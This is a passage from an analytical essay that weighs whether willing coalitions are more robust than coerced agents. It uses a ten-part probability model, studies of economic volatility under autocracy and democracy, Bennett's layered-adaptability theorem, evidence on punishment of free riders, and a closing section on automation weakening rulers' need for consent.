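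Neither experiment tests what happens when enforcement stops. The fine applied automatically in every round, so the Brown students never had a chance to keep to the plan unsupervised or to repair it. Endorsement is also often conditional. After two bad years, the saleswoman may give up on exporting sooner than the frightened clerk does, while the engineer has more reason to stay and help find out what went wrong.

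### A model with ten parts

A small model shows that whether endorsed plans are more robust depends on the task. Suppose an agent has ten parts. In the coerced version, a controller keeps control with probability 0.95 in each period. All ten parts comply while it has control, and none do when it loses control. In the endorsed version, even willing parts are sometimes ill, mistaken or unconvinced, so each part complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others.

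If the plan needs at least *k* parts, endorsement succeeds with probability

Σ C(10, *j*) × 0.9^*j* × 0.1^(10 − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to 10,

where C(10, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* parts out of ten. The table gives the chance of success in one period, along with two variations. In the first, colleagues cover for half of all absences, so each part's job gets done with probability 0.95. In the second, the parts share some of their doubts. In one period out of 20, bad news reaches everyone and each part complies with probability only 0.5. In the other periods the probability is about 0.92, so the average is still 0.9.

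| Parts needed | Controller | Endorsement | Endorsement with cover for absences | Endorsement with shared doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.950 | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.953 |
| 8 | 0.950 | 0.930 | 0.988 | 0.916 |
| 9 | 0.950 | 0.736 | 0.914 | 0.776 |
| 10 | 0.950 | 0.349 | 0.599 | 0.417 |

When seven complying parts are enough, the endorsed agent fails about once in 78 periods and the coerced agent once in 20. Over 20 periods, the endorsed agent has a 77 per cent chance of never failing, against 36 per cent for the coerced one. The endorsed agent's failures are also milder, because six parts still comply in 87 per cent of them, whereas none comply when the controller fails.

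If all ten parts must comply, the endorsed plan succeeds only about a third of the time. To match the controller, each part would have to be 99.5 per cent reliable. Keeping a secret is this kind of task, because one conspirator who talks can reveal it, whereas a village can still bring in the harvest if three of its ten workers are missing. An agent can often change a task so that it no longer depends on everyone, for instance by training two people for every job, and a willing coalition has more to gain from doing so than a coerced one.

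The shared doubts are a serious problem for the argument because they remove nearly all of endorsement's advantage when seven parts are needed, even though each part is as reliable on average as before. If all ten parts complied in 90 per cent of periods and none did in the rest, endorsement would succeed with probability 0.9 however many parts the task needed. That is worse than the controller at every threshold, though much better than the 0.349 that independent parts would achieve when all ten are needed. Willing members who talk freely and follow the same news may be especially likely to lose confidence together. But free discussion also helps them find a repair, so overall it could raise or lower reliability.

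The probabilities are invented, and a controller who kept control with probability 0.99 would beat plain endorsement even when seven parts were enough. The model also includes only brief lapses. If one lapse ends the controller's power for good, while a willing coalition can try again next period, coercion looks worse over a long life than it does in the table.

### Calm years and rare collapses

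On average, 9.5 parts comply under the controller and 9 under endorsement. The number also varies more under the controller, with a variance of 4.75 against 0.9. Both results are the reverse of Ngo's claim that repression lowers the average outcome and makes it less variable. But the model counts only compliance, while Ngo's claim is about outcomes. Those also depend on how good the plan is, and a group that silences its critics may comply perfectly with a bad plan.

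Whether his claim about variation holds depends on how long one watches the firms. The firm that allows open argument, and so makes 10 or loses 2 in a year, averages 4 with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 6. Suppose its repressive rival makes 2 in 98 years out of 100 and loses 48 in the other two, when the staff walk out. The rival averages 1 a year with a standard deviation of 7, so its results vary more over its whole life. Yet it has an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without a walkout, and anyone who studied only those ten years would conclude that its results never vary.

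So repression can reduce variation in ordinary years and increase it overall, which is one more reason to keep it for short emergencies.

### Growth under autocracy and democracy

Countries give some evidence about how this works in practice. In 1991 the economist Raaj Sah argued that centralised societies should have more variable fortunes because they depend on the judgement of a few fallible people. Suppose each person's estimate of the best tax rate is typically wrong by 9 points. A ruler deciding alone would typically be wrong by that much, but the average of nine people's estimates would typically be wrong by only 3 points if their errors were independent, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Averaging nine people's judgements therefore rarely gives a brilliant or disastrous result, whereas a single ruler might produce either.

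Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira tested Sah's idea in 2002. They found that growth rates differed more among autocracies than among democracies, and varied more over time within an autocracy than within a democracy. The best and worst performers were both more likely to be autocracies.

In 2005 Jones and Olken studied 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so if growth regularly changes afterwards, the leader probably mattered. They found that growth did change, most strongly in autocracies, but found no such effect in democracies. This directly supports Sah's mechanism, in which a country's fortunes change with its leader when one person makes the decisions.

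These studies count against Ngo's claim if autocracy is a fair measure of repression. But they mostly compare established systems, and Ngo is also thinking of the period when suppressed conflicts come into the open. A dictatorship that starts to tolerate dissent may face a very uncertain decade and still end up steadier than before.

It is also hard to prove that democracy causes the stability. Poor countries and oil exporters tend to have volatile economies, and many of them are autocracies for other reasons. A crisis can also bring down a democracy, so volatility may cause autocracy as well as the reverse. Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak tried to address this in 2005 with an instrument, something that affects whether a country is democratic but doesn't affect its volatility in any other way. His instrument was whether most of the population was Muslim. His results suggested that democracy is stabilising,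 but the method fails if religion is linked with volatility in another way, such as through oil. Newer estimates with other instruments vary, though on balance they also suggest that democracies are less volatile.

There is more work on average growth. Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson (2015) estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per head by about 20 per cent in the long run. The published version, *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, explains that democracies differ from other countries in their history, culture and institutions, and that the usual democracy scores sometimes record changes that never happened. The researchers therefore combined several sources into a simpler measure, controlled for each country's fixed characteristics and earlier growth, and used regional waves of democratisation as an instrument. Later estimates that let the effect vary by country put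 the average nearer 10 per cent, and that average could include countries that gained nothing.

In a 2022 study, Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. If he is right, studies that use official figures probably understate democracy's advantage. A government that invents growth in bad years would also make its economy look steadier than it is.

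The evidence moderately supports Ngo's first claim, since less repressive systems seem to do better on average, but it mostly counts against his second. In both cases, regime type is only a rough guide to endorsement, because many citizens of an autocracy may support it and a democracy can coerce a minority that never wins a vote.

Democracies aren't robust everywhere, either. In 1997 Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that a democracy with an annual income per head below $1,000, in 1985 prices, had an expected life of about eight years, and that none had ever fallen with an income above $6,055. This fits Ngo's view that open conflict is more dangerous when an agent has little to spare, though it doesn't show that a poor country would do better under a dictator.

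### Room to adapt at lower levels

In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett gives a mathematical reason to expect that tight control makes an agent less adaptable. He describes systems as stacks of layers. Cells make up organs and organs make up organisms, and soldiers form squads and squads form platoons. Each layer has a finite vocabulary of conditions it can bring about or recognise, and its policy is a commitment expressed in that vocabulary.

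A policy is weak, in Bennett's terms, if it leaves many further commitments open. An order to hold a bridge is weaker than one that fixes where every soldier stands at every hour. The number of statements that are compatible with a policy π and add to it (or simply repeat it) is written |Ext(π)|. Bennett proves that

ε + |*O*| ≤ 2^|Ext(π)|,

where π is the policy of the lower layer. *O* is the set of correct outputs for the layer above, and ε is that layer's "utility", Bennett's measure of how adaptable it can be. By definition, ε + |*O*| is the number of options left open by the weakest policy that still does the upper layer's job correctly.

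The proof works by counting. Suppose the squads' policy leaves three options open. In Bennett's framework, those options supply the vocabulary of the platoon above, which therefore has at most three items. Three items can form at most 2³ = 8 combinations, including the empty one, so no policy of the platoon can leave more than eight options open. If the squads' policy left ten options open, the limit would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

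The theorem assumes that the upper layer can work only with what the lower layer's policy leaves open. It also measures adaptability by counting options, whether or not they are useful. And it gives only an upper limit, so loosening the lower layer makes more adaptability possible but doesn't guarantee it. This limit rises very fast. Twenty options in the lower layer allow over a million in the upper layer, so a little freedom in the lower layer might be enough.

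More importantly for Ngo's argument, a policy can be weak without its parts being willing. Frightened officers with wide discretion count as less constrained than enthusiastic volunteers who follow a detailed script. The theorem supports delegation, but it supports endorsement only if willing members are easier to trust with discretion. That is plausible, since a ruler who fears his officers has good reason to write the script himself, but it is a claim about people that is separate from the theorem.

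Bennett also describes how excessive control can split an agent. Suppose a firm's sales division could work with plan 1, 2 or 3, engineering with 2, 3 or 4, and finance with 3, 4 or 5. Only plan 3 suits all three. If headquarters bans sales from plan 3, no common plan is left. Engineering and finance can still cooperate on plan 3 or 4, or sales and engineering on plan 2, but either way one division is left out. Bennett compares this to cancer, in which cells that have become disconnected from the body revert to goals of their own.

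The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't show how often real organisations are so close to having no common plan. Bodies with weak immune systems also get more cancer, so by the same comparison a group can break up from too little enforcement as well as too much. Bennett acknowledges that the theory would need an explicit account of time and resources before it could describe economies.

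### Coalitions that change their goals or break up

Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, has objected that coalitions are hard to predict and may lack stable goals. The objection applies to the feature that was supposed to make them robust, because parts that can repair a plan can also replace it. If the staff of the willing firm persuade one another to switch from pumps to solar panels, the firm survives, but the change may hurt a supplier who signed a ten-year contract for pump casings. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know what an advanced AI system will be aiming at in ten years.

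An agent can be robust in the sense that it keeps functioning while its goals change, or in the sense that it keeps pursuing the same goals. Endorsement supports the first kind of robustness more clearly than the second. Coercion doesn't guarantee stable goals either. Dictators change their minds, and their successors often reverse their policies, as the leader deaths in Jones and Olken's study suggest. A coalition can make itself more predictable by fixing some things in a constitution that is hard to amend, but this makes it less able to adapt.

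Letting members say what they want can also end the coalition. Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship in the late 1980s, hoping to reform the Soviet Union, and by the end of 1991 it no longer existed. One could read this as proof that repression had been holding the union together, which Ngo would predict. Even so, the union might have lasted longer without the reforms.

Whether a break-up counts as a failure depends on whether the robustness that matters is that of the whole or of its parts. When Czechoslovakia divided peacefully at the start of 1993, the composite agent ceased to exist, but both successor states kept functioning and joined the European Union in 2004. Ngo thinks the costs of secession are often smaller than its benefits. That may be right, but it defends endorsement as good for the parts, which gives no reason for satisfaction to someone who wanted the whole to last.

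### Members who cheat

Even a popular plan needs protection from people who take its benefits without doing their share. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk and colleagues had 84 people repeatedly choose between two groups. Members of both groups could contribute to a common fund that paid everyone, but only members of one could pay to punish each other. At first about a third chose the group with punishment. By the end over 90 per cent did, and contributions there were close to the maximum, while those in the other group had fallen almost to nothing.

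These people endorsed a system that could punish them. The fine in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment was similar, and it raised cooperation most among students whose own group had chosen it. So the argument for endorsement still allows an agent to use force, but it favours force that most members accept as part of the plan, much as worker bees police each other, over force that replaces their agreement.

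This answer is less convincing for the person who is punished. A thief may accept that societies need laws against theft, but a member of a banned religion doesn't accept that society needs the ban, even if 90 per cent of citizens voted for it. The group may be quite robust in both cases, because a plan that needs only seven of its ten parts still works when one is unwilling.

### Rulers who no longer need consent

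Coercion has mostly been fragile because rulers need people, and soldiers can refuse to shoot and workers can strike. Automation could weaken this check. Martin Beraja and colleagues reported in 2023 that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after episodes of unrest, and that places that had bought more then had fewer protests in conditions that usually produce them. The technology makes control easier and might make lapses rarer.

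Machines that did the work of soldiers and employees would change more, because a ruler would then depend less on people's compliance. In the ten-part model, this is like replacing nine of the parts. Endorsing a different plan wouldn't help the nine, because the tenth part's plan would no longer fail without them.

Surveillance doesn't fully solve the information problem, because people who know they are being watched can falsify their behaviour as well as their opinions. A ruler who relies on machines also has to keep control of them and of the engineers who can change what they do. The need to keep his rule robust would still give him a reason to want the engineers' willing support, but no reason to seek anyone else's.
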